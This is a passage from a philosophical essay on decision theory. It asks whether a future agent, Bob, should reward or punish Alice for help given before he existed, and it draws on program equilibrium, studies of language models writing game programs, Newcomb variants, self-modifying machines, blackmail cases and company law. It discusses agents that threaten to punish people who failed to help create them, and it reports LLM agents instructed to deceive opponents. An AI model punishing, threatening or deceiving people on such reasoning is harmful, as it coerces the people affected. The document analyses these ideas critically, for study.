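The left side is the value of the extra help the policy brings him, and the right side is what he can expect to spend carrying it out. If *h* and *k* are equal, the policy gains him nothing.

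*h* and *k* can be equal even if Alice is nearly always right. Suppose 99 out of 100 later agents never punish anyone. Alice knows this and always forecasts leniency. She is right 99% of the time, but she would have made the same forecast if Bob had been a punisher, so *h* and *k* are both zero. They are also equal if she helps because an essay convinced her that future agents are vengeful, since it would have convinced her whatever Bob was like.

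### Dependence and correlation

Bob needs a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two things are related in this way if they compute the same function, as two calculators do when they add the same numbers. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other. If the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one instead, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink.

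They also give an example in which confusing the two costs money. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for his honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains that he sends such letters in only two cases: there are no termites and he predicts that she will pay, or there are termites and he predicts that she won't. An evidential theorist pays, because paying would be excellent evidence that the house is sound. But her policy has no influence on the termites. If there are termites, she loses $1,000,000 whether or not she is someone who pays. If there aren't, she loses $1,000 if she is someone who pays and nothing if she is someone who refuses.

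Bob could make a similar mistake. Suppose hard times make people more willing to help one another and tend to produce vindictive successors. Agents who punish would then have received more help than agents who don't, even if nobody had thought about them in advance. But Bob would not have received more help by being a punisher, because his policy doesn't determine whether times were hard.

Alice's choice really depends on Bob's policy only if something she uses to choose would be different if his policy were different. If Bob will be human, she can base her forecast on how people have usually behaved, but that ties the forecast to his policy only if he decides much as they did, for the same reasons. She would do better to read his decision procedure directly.

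### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied an extreme case, called program equilibrium, in which players leave their decisions to computer programs that can read each other's source code before acting (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*). Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

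The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose the two robbery suspects each submit a copy. Both copies cooperate by keeping quiet, and both suspects score 3. If one suspect switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot confesses, and the one who switched scores at most 2. Keeping quiet is therefore an equilibrium, even though the suspects meet only once.

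CliqueBot fails to cooperate if the two programs differ by a single character. A program called FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. The programs can prove that if it had a proof, each would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. By the theorem, the proof therefore exists, and both programs cooperate. If FairBot's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

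The outcome can depend on what a program does when it finds no proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) pair a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation with one that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. They prove that the first defects and the second cooperates, so the trusting program loses out. In the reward version, the cautious course for Alice would be to help only if she finds proof that Bob will pay.

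If Alice could read Bob's program in this way, and he could not swap it for another that looks the same to her, *a* would be close to 1. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if she can always change what her program does without changing what the other player observes. They prove that if both players can do this, and neither randomises, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. Testing the program is only a partial remedy, because the program can behave differently outside the tests.

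In the reward version, this means that Alice doesn't help. In the punishment version, the theorem still allows the Nash equilibrium in which she helps because of a threat that Bob would not want to carry out, and ruling out that equilibrium requires backward induction. Duclaux and colleagues simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma with partial transparency and found that programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

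This kind of transparency is hard to achieve. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot, but Lin and colleagues note that no general method can establish what an arbitrary program will do. A neural network is even harder to read, because its policy consists of millions of numbers that mean nothing to another agent.

Program equilibrium also gives the updateless view only limited support. Duclaux and colleagues describe the programs as commitment devices, and say that company bylaws or a constitution could serve as programs too. A player who submits a program commits herself, and even a causal theorist would submit one because of its effect on the other program. The results explain how Alice could accurately know Bob's policy, but they don't show that he has a reason to keep to it once she has acted, and they require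 somebody to write his program before she decides.

### Language models in open-source games

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can read and write programs for such games. They first gave the models 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

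Some programs' names give away their strategy, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also removed the comments and class names. In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0% correct on the first set of altered programs and 84.2% on the harder set. Asking a weaker model to reason step by step could greatly improve its score, as with Mistral Small, which went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. The models had more trouble with programs that make random choices.

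These scores suggest that a language model could predict another program's policy with accuracy well above the 51% that Bob needs. But the test was about how a program treats someone who always cooperates, and Alice needs to know how Bob would treat someone who refuses.

In the next experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the models write the programs. They used Kimi K2 to create three types of agent. One type maximised its score, another did so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and the third had instructions to deceive where that helped. They paired the types in ten runs of ten stages each. At every stage, each agent looked at the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a program to play ten rounds. The programs could read each other's current code as they played.

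The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a harder game in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent collects one of that colour.

In both games, the programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. The agents kept adapting to each other, though. From the second stage on, a language model judge classed only 9.9% of their responses as developed independently of the opponent's last program. The agents had learned to respond to what the opponent had done. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple programs that return cooperation for cooperation and don't need to read any code.

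Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the coin game, the agents that maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive one.

This is weak support for the idea that reading code produces cooperation, because repetition can sustain cooperation without code-reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier study in which learning agents that were transparent to each other did not come to cooperate. Their own experiments had only two players, each with perfect access to the other's code. Alice is in a harder position because she has no earlier stages with Bob to learn from and, unless someone has already written his program, no code to read.

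### Knowingly taking a loss

If Alice refuses anyway, an updateless Bob will pay 5 to punish her, knowing that he will get nothing for it. The philosopher William MacAskill objects to this kind of choice in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory violates his proposed principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires someone who knows exactly what each option will bring to choose the one that brings the most utility.

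In MacAskill's example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you if you take that box. The right box is safe but costs a small fee. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box if you saw a bomb in the left. If it had expected you to take the left box, it would have left that box empty. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version in which the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe and will never face a prediction again.

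Functional decision theorists take the left box. With that policy, the left box would contain a bomb only if the predictor made one of its rare mistakes, and otherwise you would save the fee. Almost anyone would accept such a small risk before seeing the boxes, but you have seen them and know that this is the one case in which the policy kills you.

Defenders of the theory can point out that the rescued hitchhiker also knows exactly what each option will bring. If Guaranteed Payoffs is correct, he shouldn't pay the driver, and the driver will leave him to die. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that taking one box in Newcomb's problem has to be right once you assume the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. On this account, critics who find such recommendations implausible have not fully accepted the assumption.

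MacAskill could accept the assumption and still disagree, because it establishes which policy is best to have, while the dispute is about whether belonging to the best policy makes an act rational. Parfit and Lewis denied that it does. Schwarz, in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, calls it standard lore among decision theorists that being irrational is sometimes better for you. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would be odd to hide the correct theory of rationality from your daughter because she would do worse by following it.

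They also argue that an agent who would take both transparent boxes will almost never see the million. How well this defends Bob depends on Alice's accuracy. If she predicts his policy correctly 99% of the time, he has to punish her in only one case out of 100. If she is right 60% of the time, punishing is still the better policy by 58 to 40, but he has to do it in 40 cases out of 100, which makes his loss harder to dismiss as the result of a rare mistake by the predictor.

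A different defence is that Bob can't be sure whether he is real or simulated. If Alice forecast his behaviour by running a perfect simulation of him, the simulated Bob would have the same thoughts as the real one. Bob might then be the simulation, and his decision would still influence Alice if he were. That possibility could give even a causal theorist a reason to punish. But a human Alice who makes a rough guess about Bob runs no such simulation, and he has no reason to think he is part of her guess.

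### Predictors who reward the opposite policy

Nobody can say which policy is best without knowing which predictors exist. In Schwarz's case "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The case is therefore a difficulty for policies as well as for commitments.

In the original problem, with a perfect predictor, one-boxers come out $999,000 ahead. In Newcomb's Revenge, two-boxers come out $1,000,000 ahead. Suppose you will face one of the two problems, and the probability that it is Newcomb's Revenge is *r*. Being a one-boxer is better if 999,000(1 − *r*) is greater than 1,000,000*r*, which is true when *r* is below a threshold just under one half. So which policy is better depends almost entirely on which problem you are more likely to face.

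Functional decision theorists might call Newcomb's Revenge unfair. Schwarz sees no reason to think it less fair than Newcomb's original problem. The demon responds to a predicted act, as Newcomb's predictor does, although the act belongs to a different problem.

One of Schwarz's readers gives a better reply, which is that people constantly offer trust or power to those they judge trustworthy, and demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This empirical claim seems right for promises. If Bob is someone who pays those who helped him, he will seldom meet anyone who holds it against him.

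The reply is much weaker for threats, because many people would rather help someone forgiving. Suppose Carol's help is also worth 100 to Bob, and she gives it only if she predicts that he would never punish a refusal. She is as accurate as Alice. If he is a punisher, he can expect 100*a* − 5(1 − *a*) from Alice and 100(1 − *a*) from Carol, or 95 + 5*a* in total. If he isn't, he can expect 100(1 − *a*) from Alice and 100*a* from Carol, which adds up to 100 whatever *a* is. Being a punisher gains him as much help from Alice as it loses him from Carol, and he also loses 5 when he punishes Alice. The calculation would change again if Alice had a policy of refusing threats.

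An updateless theorist can accept all of this, since a policy is supposed to cover every situation an agent might meet. But then, until Bob knows how many people are like Alice and how many are like Carol, the theory doesn't imply that he should punish.

### What would follow from a different decision

To compare policies, Bob has to ask what Alice would have done if his decision procedure had produced a different result. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, explains that this is puzzling because Bob is asking what would be true if something logically impossible had happened. A procedure that follows fixed rules always gives the same output for the same input. If Bob's procedure leads him to spare Alice, it could not have led him to punish her given the same input, just as 6,288 + 1,048 could not have equaled anything other than 7,336.

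Topper thinks that every theory of choice faces a version of this question, since an agent has to consider options that its procedure will reject. A causal theorist has an easier version, because she imagines changing only a physical act. MacDermott and colleagues say she could find out what would follow by taking many similar agents facing the same problem, assigning them acts at random in a way that the predictor can't foresee, and recording the results. Nobody knows of a corresponding experiment for changing the output of a calculation everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that functional theorists can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn what it needs to know.

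Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap. Their worked examples give the agent a graph that already shows what depends on its decision procedure, and they call learning such graphs from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. People can also, to some extent, notice when others are predicting them and take that into account.

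MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless evidential theory as a substitute. An agent using it needs only to observe how agents with different policies fare. The researchers think its recommendations probably match those of functional decision theory except in problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion. But Bob could face such a problem. If hard times produce both willing helpers and vindictive successors, Bob will see in the records that punishers received more help. If he uses the evidential theory, he may copy them for no benefit.

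The gap matters most when Alice's reasoning only loosely resembles Bob's. If she has a copy of his program, it is reasonably clear that her forecast would have changed with his policy. If she has only a general idea that powerful agents tend to be harsh, it is unclear whether any of her thinking counts as a rough version of his calculation, and no existing account specifies how close the resemblance has to be. If there is no resemblance, Bob would lose 5 by punishing her and gain nothing. But even a slight resemblance could make punishment the better policy, since he needs her to predict his policy only a little better than chance.

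## Can a commitment cover what happened before the agent existed?

When Alice decides, Bob has made no promise and adopted no plan. Suppose that once he exists, he can rewrite himself into an agent that pays everyone who helped him before then. Would he have any reason to do so, given that Alice made her forecast before he could rewrite himself?

### Committing before the prediction

For a causal theorist, a commitment can affect only the predictions that come after it. Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), divides the problem into two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has the information she will use. During this stage you can still influence whether she fills the opaque box, so Burgess thinks you should commit to taking only that box. After that, you can no longer influence her, and Burgess thinks the evidence clearly supports taking both boxes.

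A commitment has to come before she gets her information, not just before she fills the box. If she studies you on Monday and fills the box on Wednesday, a commitment made on Tuesday comes too late. She may have predicted on Monday that you would make it, but making it doesn't cause her prediction.

Burgess treats the problem as one in which the prediction and the choice have a common cause. People who take one box can expect to do well, and people who take both can expect to do badly. But he argues that each of these expectations uses evidence you would have only after taking the corresponding option, and that on the evidence you have while deciding, taking both boxes always looks better.

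Schwarz says the advice for the first stage is uncontroversial. But Bob has no first stage, because Alice has all her information before he exists. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem to Kavka's toxin puzzle because in both you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. Bob doesn't even have a reason to intend to pay, since Alice decides before he can intend anything.

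*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a case much like Bob's. The predictor is your great-grandfather, long dead, who was right about 80% of the time. He left the two boxes in the attic for you to open on your eighteenth birthday. If he made his prediction before you were born, you never had a chance to influence it. An evidential theorist still takes one box, because she expects $800,000 from doing so and $201,000 from taking both. On Burgess's view, you should take both. Carlsmith favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but admits that he feels more tempted to take the extra thousand in this case.

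### The successor a causal agent would build

Suppose a machine that follows causal decision theory can write its successor's program. If a predictor will examine the successor, the machine will write a program that takes one box. Logical decision theorists call the result "Son of CDT".

According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor treats the moment of its creation as a cut-off. Suppose the machine finishes writing the successor's program at noon. The successor takes one box if a predictor reads that program at one o'clock, but both boxes if she read the machine's own code at eleven and worked out what it would write. The earlier prediction may be just as accurate, but the successor treats it differently because nothing the machine wrote at noon could have caused it. Any agents the successor builds will keep the same cut-off, so even one built ten years later will check whether a predictor's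 information came from before or after that noon.

A machine that rewrites itself is in effect building a successor, so the same limit applies. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of a causal agent as one that stops caring about events once it can no longer affect them. Rewriting itself keeps the agent from losing more of these concerns but doesn't restore the ones it has already lost. If a causal agent built Bob after Alice had decided, Bob would keep his commitments to people who examined him later, but he wouldn't pay Alice.

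Some critics doubt that a causal agent would bother to write an exception for earlier predictions, because a successor that took one box in every Newcomb problem would also win the million from any predictor who examined it. Both successors do equally well with such a predictor, so the exception matters only when the predictor's information is older than the successor. In that case, the builder regards the contents of the box as settled, so it expects a successor with the exception to take both boxes and collect $1,000 more. If the builder thinks there is a 1% chance of such a problem, the exception is worth $10 to it.

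The critics are right if that chance is zero, for example because building a successor always makes the predictor start again. They are also right if the exception isn't worth writing. So the description of the successor depends on which problems the builder expects it to face. *Understanding Trust*, Demski's formal study of agents that modify themselves, doesn't assume that a modification affects only the future. Whether it does depends on how each decision problem is set up.

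### An agent that fails to correct itself

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider whether programmers could leave this problem to the machine. An intelligent system has reasons to improve how it makes decisions, so it might correct any faults in its decision theory by itself. They argue that a causal agent would correct only some of these faults.

In their example, a causal agent will play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play at time 4.

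At time 1, the agent should rewrite itself to cooperate. The copy will inherit the change, so both will cooperate and score 2 instead of defecting and scoring 1. If the agent misses this chance, each copy at time 3 will treat the other's behaviour as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, a copy expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so neither rewrites itself and both score 1. Yet the copies are identical and must decide alike, so if one had rewritten itself, the other would have too.

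The agent has the same preferences at both times, but it counts different results as effects of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein point out that maximising expected utility doesn't settle what an agent should do until we also know how it works out what would happen if it acted differently. At time 1, the agent would want to keep its current method of working this out, so it would rewrite itself to judge all its later choices that way. It would then do well in Newcomb-like problems that began after time 1 and badly in those that began earlier.

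### Blackmail with the original code

Soares and Fallenstein use two cases of blackmail to show how this limit could hurt an agent. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a machine has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher gets its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the machine at least $150 million each. After he releases it, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the machine can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He will release it only if he is sure that the machine will pay.

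Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the machine were certain to refuse, he would not release it. A causal agent that knew he was about to steal its code would pay for a device that bound it to refuse. An updateless agent wouldn't need the device, because it would compare policies and see that refusing is better.

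In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the machine's original code. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the machine gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't give in. The researcher knows about this chance, so he uses the original code to work out whether the machine will take it. A causal agent treats his conclusion as fixed and compares its own two options, with these results in millions of dollars:

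| What the researcher predicts | The machine rewrites itself | The machine leaves itself alone |
|---|---|---|
| It will rewrite itself, so he does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| It will leave itself alone, so he releases the virus | −150 | −100 |

The causal agent does not rewrite itself, because doing so never helps and may cost it $50 million. It would make the same choice even if it had the chance before the researcher obtained the original code, because rewriting itself would not alter that code. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a causal agent certain of the researcher's prediction would even pay $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it.

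A logical decision theorist rules out two of the results in the same table. The researcher's prediction comes from the code that is now making the decision, so the prediction and the decision must agree. The machine can rewrite itself and lose nothing, or leave itself alone and lose $100 million, so it rewrites itself. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an updateless causal theorist still pays because it treats the researcher's calculation as independent of its own.

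Assuming a perfect predictor makes refusal look easier than it would be in practice. If the researcher were wrong 1% of the time, a machine that always refused would lose $1.5 million on average, and one that always paid would lose $99 million. Refusing would still be by far the better policy, but one in a hundred refusing machines would face the virus and lose $50 million more than if it had paid.

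In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you are being blackmailed, can avoid ruin by paying $1, and know you will never be in a similar situation again. He thinks refusing to pay would be insane. You probably wouldn't be facing blackmail if you were the kind of person who refuses, but he doesn't see why that matters now, since you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

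Schwarz would rather give an agent enough pride to prefer a ruinous fight to giving in. That pride would protect it the way a temper protects Frank's briefcase owner. In Retro Blackmail, even a causal agent would refuse if it valued its pride at more than $50 million, and the researcher would find that pride in its original code. But somebody would have to put the pride there before the researcher gets the code. After that, a causal agent has no more reason to make itself proud than to adopt any other protection.

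Bob is in a similar position when he considers rewriting himself to pay Alice. Suppose she worked from complete plans for him and correctly predicted whether he would do it. If she predicted that he would, she helped him, and he now gets 80 if he rewrites himself or 100 if he doesn't. If she predicted that he wouldn't, she didn't help, and he gets 0 either way. If Bob is a causal decision theorist, he therefore never rewrites himself. If he is a logical decision theorist who disregards having seen what Alice did, he compares 80 for rewriting himself with 0 for not doing so.

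### When the agent's existence depends on its choice

In the cases so far, Bob exists whatever Alice does. Suppose instead that he exists only if she helps, and that she helps only if she expects him to pay. He then seems to owe her his existence as well as the benefit. But a threat to punish her for refusing no longer makes sense, because if she refuses, he will never exist. An agent can threaten people for not helping to create it only if it will come into existence even without their help.

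*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 post on LessWrong, presents a version of the promise. A trustworthy being called Omega shows you two boxes, each containing $100, and lets you take both or only Box B. Omega then tells you that a god named Prometheus created you. Prometheus looked through blueprints for human embryos and created only those he expected to grow into people who would take only Box B in this situation. His foresight was very good but not perfect.

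An updateless agent compares the two policies as if it did not yet know that it existed. If never existing is worth $0, the rest of your life is worth *V* dollars, and Prometheus is right with probability *a*, then taking only Box B is worth *a*(*V* + 100) and taking both boxes is worth (1 − *a*)(*V* + 200). If he is right 60% of the time, taking only Box B is better when your life is worth more than $100. If he is right more than two thirds of the time, it is better for any life worth living.

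The obvious objection to taking one box is that you already exist. Taking both gets you another $100 and can't make Prometheus go back and discard your blueprint. At most, it shows that he made a mistake. The same argument supports taking both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where you can see the million. Anyone who rejects it there but accepts it here needs to explain why existing is different from seeing a full box.

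The transparent version may differ because someone loses in it. Someone who would take both boxes usually finds the second box empty and goes home with only $1,000. Nobody experiences never having existed, so some readers will not regret a policy that would probably have prevented their own existence. Others, including the post's author, think the universe is better with them in it. An agent with aims beyond its own welfare has a clearer reason to care whether it exists. For example, if Bob is a charity that would save thousands of lives, those people are worse off if nobody founds him.

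Aris Katsaris, commenting on the post, proposed a harsher version in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. Katsaris says he would take the money. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, there may be 10,000 people who mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money, but Katsaris already knows that he is one who would take it.

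On the updateless calculation, he should choose mutilation as long as the mutilated life is still worth living. Suppose that an ordinary life is worth 100, the mutilation takes away 90 and the money adds 10. A policy of mutilation is worth 0.9999 × 10, or about 10, while a policy of taking the money is worth 0.0001 × 110, or about 0.01. The updateless answer is easy to accept in the original problem because the sums are small. In this version, someone who is alive and safe would have to suffer terribly for the sake of an existence he can no longer lose, which is at least as hard to accept as MacAskill's case of the bomb.

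### Evolution and parents

The post then applies the argument to natural selection, which it calls Azathoth, after a monstrous god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. You exist because your ancestors had genes that led them to have children. If you should take one box to please Prometheus, it seems you should also have as many children as you can, even by cheating or violence. The writer did not believe this conclusion and asked readers to refute it.

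Several replied that evolution does not predict anyone, whereas Prometheus modelled each person before deciding whether to create them. Natural selection preserves genes that have already spread, without any calculation resembling yours. Many people exist who have no children. If you decide not to have any, fewer people in the future will carry your genes, but your decision does not make it less likely that your grandparents had children.

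Other commenters compared the case to the smoking lesion. Certain genes may make people keener to have children and also make it more likely that those people were born, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Someone who decides against children may learn something unwelcome about their genes, but the decision doesn't change those genes. On this reading, functional decision theorists can take one box in Newcomb's problem and still ignore evolution when deciding whether to have children.

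A defender of the analogy answered that the lesion produces only an urge, whereas a gene might shape the whole process of deciding whether to have children. If you and your ancestors decided in the same way, your decision would be evidence about theirs. But people who have children because of a theory about past selection are using reasoning their ancestors had never heard of, so their decision is little evidence of how their ancestors decided. One commenter thought the argument might work on a planet where conditions stayed almost the same for a very large number of generations and nobody could pass on new ideas.

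Parents are a better example than evolution, as the post's writer later agreed, because they can think about what their children will be like. Nesov makes the same change in his comment on Carlsmith's essay by describing a grandfather who has children only if his grandchildren would take one box. But the grandfather's ability to predict them is limited. If he would have had the same children whatever his grandchildren were going to be like, the grandchildren don't owe their existence to taking one box.

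### A father who used the same theory

Schwarz objects to functional decision theory with a case of this kind that involves no predictor. In Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory.

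If functional decision theory recommended against having children, the man's father would probably have had none, and the man would probably not exist. According to Schwarz, the theory therefore advises him to have children and be miserable. A causal theorist in his position has no children and a much better life. Schwarz objects that, besides the consequences of the man's own character, the theory counts what would have happened to everybody else who followed it, including people who made their decisions before he was born.

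A defender of functional decision theory who writes as Heighn considers the case unfair because the father follows functional decision theory even when his son follows causal decision theory. The son then benefits from a decision that his own theory would have opposed. In a fairer version, the father always follows the same theory as the son. Fathers who follow causal decision theory then have no children, so there are no causal sons to have better lives.

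*Contra Heighn* *Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*

 replies that it sometimes doesn't pay to be rational if someone has rigged the world against rational people. The fairer version also doesn't settle the dispute. The sons who exist are all miserable, and functional decision theory comes out ahead only if we count the causal sons who were never born as having lost something.

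Schwarz allows that we might judge a decision theory by asking whether an engineer should build it into an agent. In Procreation, the answer depends on when the engineer starts work. If she designs only the son, his father has already decided, and she should make him a causal decision theorist. If she designs the whole family before any of them exists, and values their existence as the son does, she may do better to give them all functional decision theory. Likewise, an engineer who builds Bob after Alice has helped gains nothing by making him pay Alice, while one who could show Alice the plans beforehand might gain a great deal.

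### Commitments from before the universe began

If only the date of the commitment matters, an agent could pretend to have made it as early as possible. The boldest proposal is that you should always do what a causal decision theorist would have committed to before the universe began, if making the commitment had been possible and required no sacrifice. No predictor could then have gained her information before the commitment. The machine would refuse in Retro Blackmail, and Bob could treat his promise to Alice as if he had made it before either of them existed.

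But even a commitment that old would give Bob a reason to pay only if Alice's forecast depended on it.

The proposal also fails to replace the logical notion of dependence. Imagine that two alien species build machines so soon after the universe begins, and so far apart, that nothing has affected both. By coincidence, the machines run identical programs. When they meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, neither could have influenced the other by committing itself, however early. A causal theorist therefore sees no reason for them to have committed themselves to cooperating, even though they are certain to act alike. A commitment to cooperate with any machine they found to be running the same program would help only if they could inspect each other before choosing.

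It is also unclear what the imaginary agent is supposed to know. Carlsmith illustrates this with the counterfactual mugging problem. Omega picks a distant digit of pi without knowing whether it is odd or even. If it is odd, she will ask you for $1,000. If it is even, she will give you $1,000,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid had it been odd. The digit is odd, and she asks for the money.

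If you had considered the offer when you thought odd and even were equally likely, a policy of paying would have had an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. But that digit of pi was odd even before the universe began. An imaginary agent who knew all of mathematics would never have committed to paying, while one who knew less might have. We can't determine which of them to imitate by moving the commitment to an earlier date.

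Carlsmith adds that perhaps nobody has ever been in the position the theory requires. You have to remember that Omega makes such offers while forgetting what the digit is, and there may have been no time when you knew about the offers but not the digit. Going back to an earlier point in your life doesn't obviously help, since you knew less as a child and may have held beliefs you now reject. Going back to before your birth is worse, because it is unclear what an unborn soul would know, or whether it would be certain that 2 + 2 is 4.

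Bob did not exist earlier, so any earlier commitment has to come from an imaginary predecessor, and somebody has to decide what that predecessor wants. The date of the commitment doesn't settle this. If the predecessor wants whatever Bob wants, it may commit him to threatening Alice. If it doesn't know whether it will turn out to be Alice or Bob, and cares equally about both, it will prefer that Alice commit to helping, since her help loses 10 and gains 100, and Bob would then have nothing to punish.

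Even if the imaginary agent's knowledge and wishes were settled, it would face an enormous calculation, because it would have to prepare for every world it might find itself in. Carlsmith wonders whether it would commit a stranded hitchhiker to paying the driver, or to refusing the lift so that his younger self would be less tempted to wander into the desert. Nesov points out that setting aside more knowledge leaves more possibilities to cover, which makes it less likely that a real agent can complete the reasoning and act on it. Alice would also have to follow the reasoning, at least roughly, for her forecast to depend on its result.

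An imaginary commitment also leaves the agent free to do otherwise. Replying to a reader, Carlsmith agrees that people who have literally closed off their other options don't violate MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, since they no longer have a choice. But he says this defence works only if they really made the commitment. Bob never made one, so he can still keep the 20.

Carlsmith suspects that the argument over Parfit's hitchhiker is largely verbal, since both sides agree that the hitchhiker should commit himself in the desert if he can. The disagreement about Bob is harder to dismiss as verbal, because Bob spent no time in the desert. The two sides have no earlier commitment to agree on, and they give him opposite advice about whether to pay.

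## Can someone else make the commitment for a future agent?

Bob can't promise Alice anything before he exists, but the people who plan to create him can. Suppose a founder tells Alice that Bob will pay her 20 if she helps. The question of whether Bob then owes the money also arises in company law, because many businesses start before anyone registers the company that will own them. *Crossing Time's Boundaries* (Omar, 2005) describes people renting premises, hiring staff and ordering supplies for a company whose formation is often an afterthought. Lawyers call these people promoters, and their agreements pre-incorporation contracts.

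### Wine for a hotel company that did not exist

The leading English case is *Kelner v Baxter* (1866). Three promoters agreed to buy £900 worth of stock, including wine, from Kelner for a hotel in Gravesend. They signed "on behalf of" the company that would run it. According to the Law Reform Committee of South Australia's *Reform of Company Law Relating to Pre-Incorporation Contracts* (1980), the promoters signed on 27 January and the future directors met and resolved to ratify the purchase on 1 February, but the company did not exist until 20 February. The hotel used the wine, the company failed, and Kelner sued the promoters personally and won.

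Ratification normally lets people approve something that another person did in their name without permission. If a friend buys a painting for you without asking and you later approve, the law treats you as having authorised the purchase from the start. Cassim explains in *Pre-Incorporation Contracts* that this could not work for the hotel because ratification reaches back to the moment when the agent made the contract, and no company existed then to authorise it. A resolution passed after 20 February would have failed for the same reason.

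The contract therefore bound either the men who had signed it or nobody. The judges held that it bound the men, because otherwise it would have had no effect. Willes J thought that signing on behalf of the unformed company meant no more than ordering corn on behalf of one's horses.

The South Australian committee called this comparison spurious, because the other judges accepted that the contract would have bound the company if it had existed. The committee also doubted that the promoters had meant to take on the debt themselves. The promoters' resolution of 1 February suggests they thought they could already act for the company, and the court refused to hear evidence about their intentions.

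In a later case, *Newborne v Sensolid* (1954), the contract bound nobody. A company that did not yet exist had agreed to sell some ham, and the buyer refused delivery because the market price had fallen. Newborne, the promoter, had signed only to confirm the company's own signature. The court held that the contract was supposed to be with the company, so there was no contract for Newborne to enforce.

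### The British rule

In Britain, Parliament has since removed the distinction between these two cases. Under section 51 of the *Companies Act 2006*, which restates an older provision, if someone makes a contract for a company that does not exist yet, the contract takes effect as one with that person, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. According to the official note to the section, the company owes nothing until a new contract on the same terms replaces the old one. This replacement, called novation, needs the other party's consent, although a court can infer the new contract from how both sides behave.

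A company can't be sure of getting the benefit of a contract its promoters made before it existed just by acting on it. Omar describes a 1904 case about an option to lease land that might contain coal. The company drilled, found coal and tried to take up the option, but the court held that its conduct was too ambiguous to have created a new contract.

The signatories bear the risk in the meantime, and it can be large. In one case, a record company advanced £6,000 for a pop group called Cheap Mean and Nasty. The promoter had signed for Fragile Management Limited, which nobody ever formed, and he had to repay the money. Legal Futures' *Law firm faces £5.1m breach of contract claim* reports a 2015 case about a law firm that had signed for a company buying property, when neither side knew that the company did not exist.

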